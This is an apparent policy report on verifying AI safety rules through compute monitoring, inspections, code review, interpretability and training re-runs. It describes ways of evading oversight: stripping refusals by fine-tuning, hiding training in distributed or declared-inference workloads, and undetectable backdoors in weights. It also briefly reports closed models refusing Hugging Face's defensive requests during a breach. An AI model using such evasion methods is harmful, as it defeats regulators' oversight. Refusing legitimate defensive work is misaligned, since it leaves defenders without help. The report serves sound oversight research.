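Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. At 40% utilisation, the example company's total is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.5 × 10⁶ × 4,000 = 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it has to assume a value. If it assumed 30%, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴, and the company would appear to be below the European threshold. Providers should therefore report the chip-hours as well as the final figure, so that an inspector can redo the calculation with other assumptions.

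Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers submit these totals twice a year for large customers in high-risk places. They also want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could divide its work among several of them. Companies that own their data centres pose a different problem because they are their own providers. Heim and colleagues argue that the duties should apply to internal use as well. An inspector would then rely on the company's own account, so outside evidence would matter more.

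American rules are moving towards closer control of who uses the chips, though for reasons of national security. In July 2026 export law did not directly regulate access through the cloud. But since 19 November exporters have needed licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries including China, as Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has. Operators now have a legal reason to find out who their large customers are, which could also help a safety inspector. But the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it does not help identify a domestic developer without a filter.

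### Checking what developers declare

A developer can tell the regulator that it has trained a large model. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. Declarations cost little, are available immediately, and commit the company to a specific account that an inspector can compare with other people's records.

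The example company might declare one training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on 4,000 chips, which should take about 8.3 million chip-hours. If the cloud provider billed it for 12.5 million, the company has to explain the other 4.2 million. It may have used those hours for failed runs, experiments or serving customers, but they would also have been enough for another training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and Thiergart describe the same approach for international agreements, in which a data centre accounts for its chips' activity until too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. A verifier can strengthen the account by re-running samples of the declared work.

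Inspectors can also check a company's reported chips against its electricity use. A cluster of 4,000 H100s should draw about 4 MW during training, so a steady draw of 7 MW at a company that reported only those chips would suggest it has others. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could use a site's energy use to estimate how many operations it performed, but warn that the estimate may reveal only large violations. Utilities hold the consumption data, and a domestic regulator could probably obtain it more easily than a foreign one.

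Undeclared facilities are much harder to find. Satellites can spot the cooling equipment of a large data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s may occupy only 2,000 square metres, yet need cooling towers that ordinary buildings of that size rarely have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found all those above 10 MW in its sample but none below. At 1 MW the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a shipping container.

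Power records become less useful in the same way. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, so even a 10 MW load does not by itself identify an AI facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. A regulator could investigate each data centre above 10 MW, but could hardly do so for every one above 0.1 MW.

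Ansari's rating of power monitoring as "currently deployable" therefore needs to be qualified by cluster size. The example company's 4 MW cluster is too small to detect reliably, although its model is above the European threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and they can't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100s. For a developer of the example company's size, sales and billing records look more promising than satellites.

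### Visiting the site

An inspector at the data centre can count the chips. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends its licences, a floor plan, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, photograph what they find and report any discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve it for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has raised suspicion.

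A criminal case from 2026 shows how an inspection can fail. American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China when inspectors came and saw non-working replicas with the right labels. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify people's identities, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. The strongest check they mention is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in key.

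Live video would be cheaper than a visit. An auditor could direct an employee with a camera around the building and make unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate video lower than a visit because companies could stage the scene or generate false footage with AI. They also note that international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because they concentrated on individual facilities. Similarly, an accurate count of the chips in a declared building would not reveal a building that the company left off its list.

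### Telling training from other work

Inspectors could count every chip and still not know what the chips are doing. The example company also uses chips for inference, which means running the finished model for customers. A university might use similar chips to simulate the climate. If the law applies only to training, inspectors need a way to recognise training without reading everyone's code.

Training looks different from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near full power for days or months, with occasional drops to 20–25% of full power that last only seconds. Power use during inference varies more randomly. Heim and colleagues add that training chips exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. The simplest clue is the customer's order, because someone who asks for tens of thousands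 of chips with very fast connections probably intends to train something large.

Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model. Ansari describes the same result as identifying AI *training*, which makes it sound closer to what a regulator needs. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly generated the test data by running the jobs themselves on a small range of equipment, and that real data centres are less orderly.

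A classifier with 95% accuracy would also raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, and ten of them are undeclared training runs. If the classifier is right about 95% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 50 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. This might be acceptable if an alarm leads to a question to the customer, but not if it leads to an automatic report or a suspended account. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their large jobs, using the classifier to check these declarations, and following up when the result is uncertain.

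A customer trying to disguise the work is harder to catch. Ansari rates classification as deployable only where users cooperate, and as near-term otherwise. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements and other non-intrusive signs would suffice against a determined government, though temporary access to the code would help. Newer work tests this more directly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how likely a meter outside the chips is to expose an operator who hides training, but it uses simulated power data because real measurements were unavailable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical measurements from real Nvidia H200 chips, including cases where training was hidden inside declared inference. Until such methods have worked in busy commercial data centres, a power signature is better treated as a reason to ask questions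 than as proof of a violation.

### What compute cannot reveal about a safeguard

Even if every part of this system worked, the inspector would learn only that the example company had trained a large model, not whether the model has a weapons filter. Heim and colleagues conclude that, without seeing the customer's code or data, providers currently cannot verify details such as the training data or whether a particular safety test took place.

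More precise meters would not solve this, because safeguards use so little compute. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. If the company's filter has one billion weights and reads the same text as a main model with 100 billion weights, it adds about 1% to the compute used. Ordinary changes in customer demand would hide the difference. Refusal training also uses little compute, since fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

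Compute records are still useful for deciding whom to inspect. They can also contradict a company that denies having trained a large model.

### Objections to monitoring compute

Companies object that usage records could reveal commercial secrets. A competitor who knew when the example company started a large run, and how many chips it used, could guess its release plans. Ansari also reports concerns about personal privacy and civil liberties. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of this information and could share just summary figures about very large customers, releasing details only when an investigation requires them. This answers the privacy objection for most users, who would never come near the limits. It helps the few large developers less, because even their summary figures are sensitive, so a regulator would need strict rules on storing and sharing them.

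The cost depends on which checks a regulator chooses. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully make up the shortfall. They would therefore leave much of the work to exporters and private auditors, but the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors yet. It would be cheaper to start with billing records and send inspectors only where the figures are inconsistent.

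Some critics worry more about who would control the system. Several proposals go beyond monitoring and would let an authority disable chips remotely. Ansari observes that this would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing. Governments could also abuse a chip register, and large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors. Cloud providers have their own interests, since some develop AI or partner closely with companies that do. Some proposals would share the power to disable chips among several governments, but Ansari found no detailed design. This objection is much stronger against remote shutdown than against record-keeping, because a regulator can require usage reports without being able to switch anything off.

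The most fundamental criticism is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ansari quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, and they can improve a finished model without adding to its training total by letting it work longer on each question. The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. One group of researchers has recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. That would exempt the example company without making its model any less dangerous.

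Supporters can reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure danger if its purpose is to decide whom to look at first. Tax authorities examine large companies more closely without assuming that they are all dishonest. Heim and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly and adding other signs of risk, such as training on biological data. This is a good defence of using compute to find large developers, but not of a law that ignores everyone below the threshold, where a developer can cheaply fine-tune someone else's model.

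## Small developers and modified open models

Suppose a three-person firm downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion weights and adapts it to answer questions from an online shop's customers. A law requiring a weapons filter would cover this firm as well as the example company. But the firm has never trained a large model or bought a cluster of chips, so an inspector would not find it through compute records. There may be thousands of such developers, and nobody has a complete list.

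### What eight chips can do

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power behind 36 techniques used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each estimate covers the experiments in the paper that introduced the technique. According to the summary in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, researchers developed around half of the techniques with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total. One technique was the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which its inventors developed on a single machine with eight older chips.

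Eight H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together do 3.2 × 10¹⁵ a second and reach 10²¹ operations in about 3.6 days. They draw roughly 8 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. *Verifying Restrictions* calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable" because its author knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

Barnett's estimates could be too low or too high. He counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, and the inventors used more compute than he estimated. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more sparingly. He also left out techniques that companies keep secret. Among techniques that needed a significant number of operations, the number required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the median technique would take about 10²⁴ operations and the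 median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A developer using that much hardware would leave sales and billing records.

*Verifying Restrictions* cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at a larger scale, and a 2025 study in which several of the most important techniques gave different benefits at small and large scale. Developers therefore have to test an idea on many more chips to learn whether it improves a frontier model, and inspectors are more likely to notice these larger tests. A hidden laboratory could probably invent techniques, but would have trouble turning them into a leading model unnoticed. The three-person firm doesn't need to do either, because it starts from a finished model.

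### Changing a model that someone else trained

Fine-tuning the firm's downloaded model on 10 million tokens of shop conversations would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual formula. Eight H100s could do that in about half an hour.

The firm has to run its own filter, and fine-tuning can weaken or remove the model's refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports that a small amount of further training can be enough to remove them. This is significant because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

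Developers can also remove safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless training data weakened a model's refusals. The three-person firm could therefore unknowingly sell a model that answers weapons questions. The firm could catch this with little effort by repeating a standard set of refusal tests each time it changes the model. For careless small developers, a duty to run those tests and keep the results may achieve more than trying to find the developers.

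Deliberately removing safeguards is harder with the largest open models, which take substantial compute and expertise to modify and run. But once one team publishes a version without safeguards, others can download it. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) describes an early example, "Llama 2 Uncensored". Its creators removed the safety features from a Meta model, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered the result as a free download.

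*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that most companies selling access to closed models let customers fine-tune them, and that researchers have weakened safeguards this way too. It concludes that restricting open models would not address the underlying problem. This is a fair criticism of any rule that covers only open models. Still, the seller of a closed model can inspect a customer's training data, test the result and close the account, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this after the download.

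### Training spread over many sites

Compute monitoring works best when a large training run takes place in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two alternatives. A developer could spread the run over several clusters (distributed training), or members of a community could contribute their own computers (decentralised training). Either could make a run harder to detect and to stop. Ansari calls this argument the strongest sceptical position in the literature on compute governance, and warns that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

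*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports simulations of such runs and concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing compute threshold using sites too small for the proposed reporting rules. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published runs of this kind, the largest of which used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a twenty-fifth of the example company's total. Rahman also estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as one in a single place. He considers this too expensive to attract developers now, though some might pay it if regulation blocked the normal route. They would still need millions of dollars' worth of chips, so only well-funded developers could hide this way, not three-person firms.

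Spreading out a run takes more chips in total, so a register that covers most of the world's chips would be especially useful against it. Rahman recommends combining a register with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and limits on both the memory and the speed of unregistered hardware. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, which would bring many more innocent operators under surveillance.

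### Cheaper training and the lag of open models

Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example company's model two months later while staying below the European threshold. After a little over four years, eight H100s could train a model of that ability in a year. These projections assume that the trend continues and that savings found in huge runs carry over to small ones. The evidence about scale makes the second assumption doubtful.

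Some large reductions in training compute have already happened. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on superior chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if it is accurate, training the model on eight of the same chips would have taken about 40 years.

Small developers get most of their capability from large developers who give away their weights, so the lag between open and closed models matters. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and that the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

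Other measurements suggest a longer lag. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It also cautioned that private testers often run open models through outside services, which may make those models look worse than they are. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Chinese models, many of them open, might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger protection against copying closed models' outputs.

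Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks and trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. That puts it roughly level with the best closed models of early 2026, when OpenAI first rated one of its models "high" for cybersecurity risk. Z.AI cannot recall copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can change the safeguards on its model or withdraw it.

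### Screening thousands of developers

A regulator might look for missing safeguards by sending automated test requests to the products of every small developer on a list. Suppose the list has 10,000 developers, 1% of whom are in breach. The tests detect 90% of the breaches and wrongly flag 5% of the other developers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 90 | 10 | 100 |
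| Complying | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are real. As with the classifier for training runs, false alarms outnumber real ones because breaches are rare. In general, if a share p of developers is in breach, and the check catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the proportion of flags that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

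Catching every breach would raise this proportion only to 17%. Reducing the false flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. The regulator could also run a second, equally accurate check on the 585. If the two checks' errors were independent, about 106 developers would remain flagged, of whom 81 would be in breach. But the two checks together would miss 19 breaches instead of ten. The errors also might not be independent, because a product that causes an error in one automated test may well cause one in the next.

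The regulator would do better to start with developers who have given some reason for suspicion, such as advertising a model without restrictions. In a group where 10% are in breach, about two-thirds of the developers flagged by the original check would be in breach. Whichever group the regulator chooses, a flag should still lead to a question rather than a penalty. The 1% in this example is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. The calculation also leaves out developers who are not on the list.

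### Five ways to respond

A regulator can act at several points between a model's publication and any harm it might cause. The table compares how well each response would reach the careless three-person firm and a developer who is hiding.

| Response | Who has to act | Careless firm | Hidden developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosts and cloud services | Model-sharing sites, cloud providers | Usually reached | Reached only while using these services |
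| Registration | Developers and their customers | Reached if it sells to businesses | Mostly missed |
| Safeguards that resist removal | Publishers of open-weight models | Reached through the model it downloads | Slowed down |
| Controls at the point of use | Services that run models, suppliers of dangerous materials | Reached on a hosted service | Reached when buying materials |
| Stronger defences | Possible victims and public bodies | Harm reduced | Harm reduced |

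Small developers depend on a few larger organisations. They download models from sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, and many rent their chips. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least three H100s just to hold it in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore see the sites that store and run models as the main remaining place for identity checks and monitoring. A site could require everyone who uploads a modified model to name the original and publish its safety test results. If the uploader doesn't name the original, software can help to identify it, though a determined person can defeat the software.

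Hosts lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Harris gives the example of GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained to produce hate speech. Hugging Face removed it after more than 1,500 downloads, but it remained available elsewhere. Cloud providers struggle instead with the volume of requests. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that customers who train large models are few and identifiable, while customers who run models send vast numbers of small, often automated requests. Identity checks are therefore more practical for large rentals than for every request.

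Registration could give customers a role in enforcement. Under Hadfield's proposal, developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, data, tests and known risks, and commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that it was registered. The online shop would then have a reason to ask the three-person firm whether its model is registered. Hadfield would start only with frontier models and does not want disclosure to be a major burden on small developers.

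Harris proposed covering many more models. He suggested several criteria for classing a model as higher-risk, any one of which would be enough, including a training cost above $100,000 and more than 10 billion weights. The firm's model has ten times that many weights. European guidance falls in between. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Adapting a model for a shop probably wouldn't count, but deliberately removing its refusals might. None of these systems does much about people who give away models anonymously or couldn't pay a fine.

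Tamper-resistant safeguards would shift inspection to the companies that publish powerful open-weight models, a much smaller group. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Tse and colleagues cite several studies, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information in a document or through a search tool. Filtering also seems better suited to biological weapons than to cyberattacks, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

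Safeguards that developers add after training are weaker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training, a small fraction of what a capable developer could do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is not yet clear whether developers can make tampering hard enough to meaningfully hinder misuse. It identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

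A regulator could require that test for every powerful open-weight model and limit how much dangerous ability a skilled team can recover within a set budget. It would have to apply the limit before the weights are published. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

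Controls at the point of use do not require an inspector to know who trained or changed the model. A cloud service can put its own filter around any model it runs, which the customer can't remove by fine-tuning. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found that 15 of 20 such mechanisms already had a basis in commercial technology, but judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. People who run a model on their own machines also escape these controls.

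Some harmful uses, however, require physical materials. Harris proposed duties for suppliers of custom molecules and synthetic genetic material, which someone would need to turn a model's advice into a weapon. A supplier that screens its orders protects against weapons made with any model's advice, whether the model is closed, open or not yet published. Screening does not prevent fraud or malicious software, which don't require these materials.

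The remaining option is to accept that some unsafe models will circulate and prepare for them. Tse and colleagues include better cybersecurity, screening of genetic orders and public education among the measures that let a society withstand more misuse. Because open models lag the best closed models by a few months, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Whether a few months is long enough depends on the weakness, since a software company may repair a fault in days while a hospital with old equipment may take years.

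Open models can also help defenders. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company tried to use closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used Z.AI's open GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on the spread of open-weight models. A rule that kept everyone from using such models would have deprived Hugging Face of a tool it needed.

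### Privacy and free inquiry

Regulators routinely inspect companies that sell powerful products. Finding every group of eight chips would be more intrusive, because the chips can be in a university office or a private house. Inspectors would have to search the rooms and computers of many people who had done nothing wrong, like the 495 complying developers in the screening example. Monitoring how people use models is even more intrusive. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that watching individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than watching training runs.

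Inspectors could instead watch the people who have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough to make this feasible. The measures it lists include monitoring software on work devices, interviews and lie detectors. But the list is meant for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and the paper warns that some measures might turn out to be undesirable. Such measures would be grossly disproportionate for checking whether a shop's chatbot has a filter.

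Broad monitoring could also discourage useful work. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers need access to weights for some studies of how models work. Others adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, or run them locally because their data must stay on site. A student who had to justify each experiment to an inspector might choose another subject. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralised training could limit the concentration of power in a few companies, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow would increase it. When the White House hinted in July 2026 at banning Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models, @IT reports. Many of these companies sell or use open models, so their opposition is partly commercial.

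These objections are strongest against searching private machines and much weaker against rules for what developers publish or sell. A regulator can test a product on the market without knowing what its maker does at home. The law could also require the regulator to get a court's permission, based on specific evidence, before examining a private computer.

### How much risk do small developers pose?

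Most small developers do not want to help anyone build a weapon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Many small developers also work with models well below the frontier. Tse and colleagues argue that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply elsewhere, and recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for such models. On this view, inspecting thousands of small firms would waste time that inspectors could spend on the few companies whose mistakes affect millions of users.

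This is persuasive for the three-person firm, but it doesn't follow that small developers are harmless as a group. A person with modest equipment can pass on a dangerous model that a better-equipped team has modified. Comparing a release with what is already available also has a weakness, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, because a series of releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. And since open models are only months behind the frontier, models "well below the frontier" become more capable every year.

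A developer's size is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A hobbyist experimenting with a weak model hardly needs an inspector's attention. If the same hobbyist published a near-frontier model without its safeguards, that could do more harm than a gap in the example company's filter, because the company can repair its filter but nobody can recall the published copies.

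## Inspecting code and development records

Suppose the law lets an inspector into the example company to see its code, settings and records of how it built the model. Each of these can support a different claim about the weapons filter or the refusal training.

| Record | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The filter exists and requests pass through it | Whether the company runs this version |
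| Change history | When programmers added the filter, who has changed it since and who approved the changes | Changes that someone made directly on the live system |
| Build and configuration files | Which version goes into the product, and on which routes it is switched on | Settings that staff change later |
| Training data and scripts | The company prepared refusal examples and removed weapons material | Whether the training run used this data |
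| Experiment logs | The refusal training took place, and tests gave certain results | Runs and results that nobody logged |
| Saved copies of the weights | The training changed how the model answers | Why the model answers as it does |

Comparing the records with each other makes them harder to fake, because a company that invented them would have to make them all agree. The inspector could start from one entry in the filter's log, such as a blocked request, and note the filter's version number. The change history should contain that version, the build files should show when it went into the product, and the test results should cover it.

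A company could still rewrite its change history before inspectors visit. Git, the program most developers use to keep this history, labels each version with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the version's contents and the previous version's hash. Changing one old line therefore changes every later hash, but an inspector will notice only if someone outside the company already holds one of the original hashes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which inspectors could audit later. More simply, the company could send the regulator one hash a day, which would reveal practically nothing about the code.

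Training data is harder to check by sampling, because a random sample can easily miss rare material. If the inspector reads 299 random documents and finds nothing about weapons, this supports the claim that less than 1% of the documents are about them. But 1% of a dataset of 20 trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens. Running a search program over the whole collection would be better. Developers already filter their data, for instance to remove child sexual abuse material, but *Verifying Restrictions* notes that outsiders typically don't verify this.

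### Good code, missing safeguard

The code the company shows may not be the code it runs. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler often translates into the file that the computer runs. Compiling the same code twice normally gives slightly different files, because the compiler includes details such as the time and the names of folders. In a reproducible build, developers remove these differences, so anyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets an identical file. The inspector can then compile the code independently and compare the result with the company's file.

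If the inspector compiles the source code and the result matches the company's file, that is strong evidence that the file came from that code, provided that no one has tampered with the compiler. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that an altered compiler can insert instructions that appear nowhere in the source code, so the inspector should get the compiler from an independent source. The inspector must also check the live system separately to confirm that the company's machines run the matching file.

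The filter can also be in the file but switched off. Companies often keep such switches outside the code, so that staff can turn a feature on or off for some customers without releasing a new version. The inspector therefore needs the live settings for every route to the model, and a record of who changed them. The inspector should also read how the code handles a filter that crashes or responds too slowly. If the program passes the request to the model anyway, the filter may protect nobody when the service is busiest, even though every setting is on.

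Reading code can't reveal what a model has learned. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it looks the same whether the model refuses weapons questions or answers them. If the filter is also a small model, its code can't show how many dangerous requests it recognises.

Finally, there is usually too much code to read. Suppose the company has two million lines and a careful reviewer reads 300 an hour. Reading everything once would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. If programmers change 5,000 lines every working day, two more reviewers would have to work full time to keep up. The inspector can avoid most of this work by reading only the code that runs between a customer's request and the model's answer. That is much easier if all requests pass through a single point in the company's system, which a regulator could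 require.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out software that could read any developer's code and always report correctly whether the safeguard works. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. One such property is that a program never sends an answer the filter hasn't checked.

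A perfect checker for this property is impossible because it could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. For any program P, someone could write a new program that first runs P, with no access to customers, and then sends one unchecked answer. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so checking it would reveal whether P finishes.

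But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. An inspector has a particular program to check and can reject it if it is too complicated to analyse. Practical checking tools can return "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a regulator could treat "unknown" as a failure until the company simplifies its code. The company could also supply a mathematical proof that its program follows the rule. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a computer can check a finished one mechanically.

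In 2009, an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. Nobody is likely to do this for two million lines that change every day. But the part of the example company's system that sends requests through the filter might have only a few hundred lines, and a proof could establish that no request can bypass the filter. It couldn't establish that the filter recognises weapons requests, because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of a weapons request.

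### What the weights can reveal

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Weakening the pattern made a model comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones.

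An inspector could compare how strongly weapons questions trigger this pattern in the weights saved before and after refusal training. A clear difference would support the company's claim that the training took effect, but it wouldn't reveal which questions fail to trigger the pattern. The finding also suggests that refusal training can be a rather thin layer of protection.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, using interpretability tools among other methods. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its answers, and it failed. This is a good reason to give inspectors more access than customers have. But the experiment involved one model with one planted aim, and both the weights and the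 training data helped, so we can't infer from it how often interpretability alone would expose a fault.

Inspection also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can hide a trigger in certain simple models so that no feasible examination of the weights will find it. The proof doesn't directly cover large language models, but it is a reason not to treat a clean interpretability report as proof that a model has no hidden trigger. For now, such a report is better used to choose which behaviour to test or to challenge a company's account.

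### Re-running parts of the training

If inspectors can't read the weights, they can check how the company made them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for this. It is mainly meant to verify rules on large training runs, and one rule it considers would require developers to add safety training to a model that would be dangerous without it.

Each chip's built-in software would occasionally copy the part of the weights held in the chip's memory. It would do this at random times so that the company can't swap in other weights just before a copy is made. The company would store the copy, and the software would store the copy's hash where the company can't alter it. The company would also keep a training transcript of the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model from various points in the run.

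Inspectors would later pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the company would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to those weights. The inspectors would then start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the training up to the next saved copy and compare the result with that copy. They would check only a few randomly chosen segments, because repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run.

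Suppose a hidden run uses 400 of the example company's 4,000 chips, or 10%. As with tests of the filter, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all miss the run is 0.9ⁿ. Since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, inspectors who check 29 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If an owner of 100,000 chips hid a run on 400 of them, or 0.4%, inspectors would need to check 748 chips for the same chance.

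The chosen chip must also have saved a copy during the hidden run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one every ten days on average, which gives a 95% chance of at least one copy in a month. Allowing for the 5% chance of no copy raises the sample from 29 chips to 31.

Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year at an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as powerful as an H100, they would need to check 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips a year each, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI's more recent count of 20.2 million chips would roughly double the number of inspectors needed, which is still small for a worldwide system.

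Re-running segments takes more computation. Suppose the company saved 1,000 copies of its model at equal intervals. If a tenth of the segments in its transcript were false, re-running 29 chosen at random would expose at least one false segment 95% of the time. This would take 2.9% of the original compute, or about two and a half days on the company's own cluster. But if the company had falsified only one segment, the inspectors would miss it 97% of the time. The company would also have to store about 1.2 petabytes of copies, since a copy from which training can resume needs about 12 bytes per weight, or 1.2 terabytes.

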